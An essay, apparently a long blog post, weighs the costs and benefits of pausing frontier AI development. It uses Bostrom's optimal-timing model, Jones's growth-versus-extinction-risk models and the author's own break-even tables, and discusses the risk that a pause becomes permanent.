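Under a pause in training, people would lose only the extra benefit of the models that companies would otherwise have built. The benefits of existing models would probably keep growing for years, as hospitals and companies learned to use them better. People would lose more under a moratorium on data centres, because they also need chips to use existing models.

It is unclear how much AI has helped patients so far. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) lists protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images as uses of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes cures that much better AI might produce. Neither estimates how many lives AI has already saved, so the large benefits in this debate are forecasts.

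The first gains may also be slow to reach patients. Bostrom points out that many new treatments need extensive clinical trials, and then time to spread around the world. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, patients get the drug after 8.2 years instead of ten. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year without better models might hardly delay treatment.

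Economists call such bottlenecks weak links. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and his colleague Chris Tonetti, reports that automation produced around half of past economic growth. But when only some tasks are automated, the remaining ones still limit how fast the economy can grow. If software is 2% of the economy, even an unlimited supply of it would make people only about 2% richer.

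*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an estimate from Jones and Tonetti's work that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040. If that gain builds up evenly from now, a year's delay would cost about 0.3% of output a year, or some $240 for each American. But in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040, and *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30%. If the economy kept growing at its ordinary 2% during the delay, output in 2040 would be about a tenth lower in the 13% scenario and a fifth lower in the 30% one.

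People who expect the largest benefits from AI can't assume that the risks will be small. Jones thinks AI is most likely to threaten human survival if it is also powerful enough to make everyone much richer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links may even cause the dangers to arrive before the benefits. AI that is superhuman only at writing software can't transform the economy by itself, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

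### Pausing electricity in 1880

Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880, because most later technologies came to depend on electricity. They argue that if AI comes to do most research and most work, stopping it would also keep other technologies from advancing.

How well the comparison works depends on the date. People would have lost enormous benefits if the technology had been frozen in 1880, when Edison's light bulb was a few months old and his first power station in New York had not opened. They would have lost much less if it had been frozen in 1930, because factories and homes could have gone on installing machines that already worked.

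People disagree about which date AI is closer to now. Some think current models are already general enough to let robots do a fair amount of manual work, so growth could exceed 5% a year even if AI's basic abilities stopped improving in 2027. Others doubt this, and add that a limit on chips would hold back robots too, since simulating the situations robots train in takes a lot of computing power.

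The comparison is a good argument that a long pause would mean giving up a lot. But nobody in 1880 had a serious reason to fear that better generators would kill everyone, so the comparison doesn't show how much safer a pause would make us.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom argued in 2026 that most delays should be short, which surprised some readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had introduced many people to the danger of AI. He compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. A patient who refuses it avoids dying on the operating table but will probably die of the disease. Likewise, 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too without a radical advance.

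He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

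(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom's timing model is more useful. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but people die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of launching now, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m* and *n* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait, in years, is

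(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the formula gives these waits:

| Risk of launching now | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

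Very fast research soon makes the risk small enough to accept, while waiting achieves little if research is slow, unless the risk is high. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, expect a better life after launch, or dislike risking their remaining years. These assumptions change the best launch date but rarely lead to very long waits.

Another version separates the years before superintelligence exists from a pause between building it and using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to progress quickly at the start of that pause, because researchers can then study the real system, and more slowly after that. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some cases it is worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

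The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, since they have less time to wait or less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore justify a shorter delay. Healthy people in rich countries who call for a slowdown should take this seriously.

### Objections to Bostrom

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of life, and nobody knows whether superintelligence could make people live that long. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from hurrying than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

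The most important omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future people. In a foreword to the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he set aside the analysis that counts everyone who might ever live. He showed in 2003 that when all those people count, even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely. People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans, and may want their grandchildren to grow up. Bostrom replies that young people love their grandparents too, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

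A late pause is also hard to time. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to carry out such a pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a model in which the earliest months of delay help the most. At the start of rapid AI progress, a month's pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12% in relative terms. The benefit then shrinks, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good. By then, continuing to run the existing AI system is dangerous, and new safety knowledge comes too late to prevent the risks already taken. This result can reverse if stronger AI systems make safety research productive enough, as Bostrom expects. His model and the paper's both rely on guesses about how much stronger systems would help safety research, so neither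 is enough to determine when to pause.

### Growth against survival

Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone 10% richer for each year they use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing them all. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. According to Jones, people should keep using AI as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Here that ratio is ten, so they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is five, and they should stop at once.

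How long they should continue depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

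Medical progress can justify accepting far more extinction risk than wealth can. In a second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction when people first adopt it. On the more cautious view of money, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and up to 7.1% for infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. The increase is so large because people who are already rich gain little from more money but can still gain a great deal from another century of life.

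These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones (2024) says waiting may be best as long as safety research can still lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. In an August 2025 update that corrected an error in the code, a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), starts from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid pandemic to limit a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI's risks is worthwhile in most of his scenarios,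 even for people who care nothing about future generations.

He is writing about spending on safety, which need not slow AI, but the same dollar values apply to a delay. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each American. That would cover the loss of a tenth of one year's output, but not the same loss every year. Lost growth alone is therefore a fairly weak objection to a short delay that makes AI safer. The harder comparison is between the lives a delay might save and the lives that might be lost because of it.

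### How much safety must a year buy?

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. Let *s* be the share of those deaths that AI would eventually prevent, counting only treatments that need better models than we have now. If a year's delay postpones all of these treatments by a year, it costs one year's worth of prevented deaths, even if the treatments would have arrived gradually. Counting only people alive today, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by

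0.75% × *s*.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.375 points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 points |

Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction should therefore support a year's delay that removes a twenty-fifth of that risk, even if AI would prevent half of all deaths. On the same assumption, someone who puts the chance at 1% should support the delay only if it removes more than a third of the risk, which is a lot to expect from one year of safety research. At 0.3%, even a year's delay that removed all the risk would be expected to lose more lives than it saved, unless AI would prevent fewer than half of all deaths.

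Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that rate gives an average of 40 years left to live. But the true rate is now less than a third of that because many people are young, though it will rise as today's population ages. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, using a death rate of 0.75% lengthens the best delay from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

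Counting years of life may lower the break-even point further, since most people who die are old. Suppose AI would give each person it saves another ten years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person. The reduction needed at *s* = 50% then falls from 0.375 points to about 0.09. But if AI could make old people young again and let everybody live for centuries, an 80-year-old would lose about as many years as a child, and the reduction needed would go back to 0.375 points.

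Counting future people makes an even bigger difference. About 130 million babies are born each year, so another century would bring about 13 billion people, or 1.6 for each person alive now. If they count equally, the reduction needed falls to about 0.14 points. Counting a thousand years of births lowers it to about 0.02. A short delay would do these people very little harm, because AI would still arrive before most of them were born.

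Jones again compares AI with no AI at all, and reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. In one of his examples, people who give great weight to the future should accept an extinction risk of up to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer. But most future generations will still live longer if AI comes a few years late.

### If the slowdown makes nobody safer

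Suppose now that a year's delay does nothing for safety and its only benefit is protecting scientists' jobs. To be generous, assume that the world has 10 million researchers, that AI would otherwise take all their jobs, and that the delay saves those jobs for a year.

If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. For protecting jobs to justify the delay, each protected job would have to be worth 0.62 of a life that year, or $6.2 million at the American value of $10 million per life. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, each job would still have to be worth $620,000. That is far more than a researcher earns in a year, and governments could keep paying the salary without delaying AI.

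If needed work is again worth $50,000 a year to a researcher, protecting 10 million posts is worth 50,000 lives a year, so the delay is worthwhile only if AI would prevent fewer than about one death in 1,200. Using an American value of life for the whole world somewhat exaggerates the cost of delay. At $1 million per life, the threshold rises to about one death in 120. AI might prevent fewer deaths than even that, but the people building it expect it to prevent far more.

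### A pause that never ends

The break-even calculation leaves out lost income and disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. It also leaves out the harm that existing AI might do during a pause, and other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that better AI might help to prevent. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people consider the risk to everyone worse, which would make them more willing to wait.

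This estimate leaves out the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent, which could change the answer more than any other omission. Everyone alive will eventually die, so if AI would have prevented half of those deaths, a permanent ban would deprive half of the people now alive of a longer life. That is 133 times the harm of a one-year delay, so a one-year pause with a 0.75% chance of never ending does twice the expected harm that the estimate shows. If the chance is 5%, the pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about 2.9 percentage points, instead of 0.375, to be worthwhile. Counting future people doesn't solve this problem, because they would lose AI's benefits too.

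Each time a pause is due to end, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, particularly if they are neither old nor ill. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Research bans can last for decades, as the US ban on strep A vaccine trials did.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. A pause by one leading company ends once a rival catches up. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere, but it is also the most likely to stop everyone from building a dangerous system.

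Some supporters of a pause reply that the dangers Bostrom describes are mostly those of failed pauses, and that the world would lift a successful one once there was broad agreement that AI was safe. That may be how a pause should work, but anyone deciding whether to support one has to consider how it might go wrong. An expiry date that only a vote in Congress can extend would reduce the danger, but development might then resume before anyone had made AI safe.
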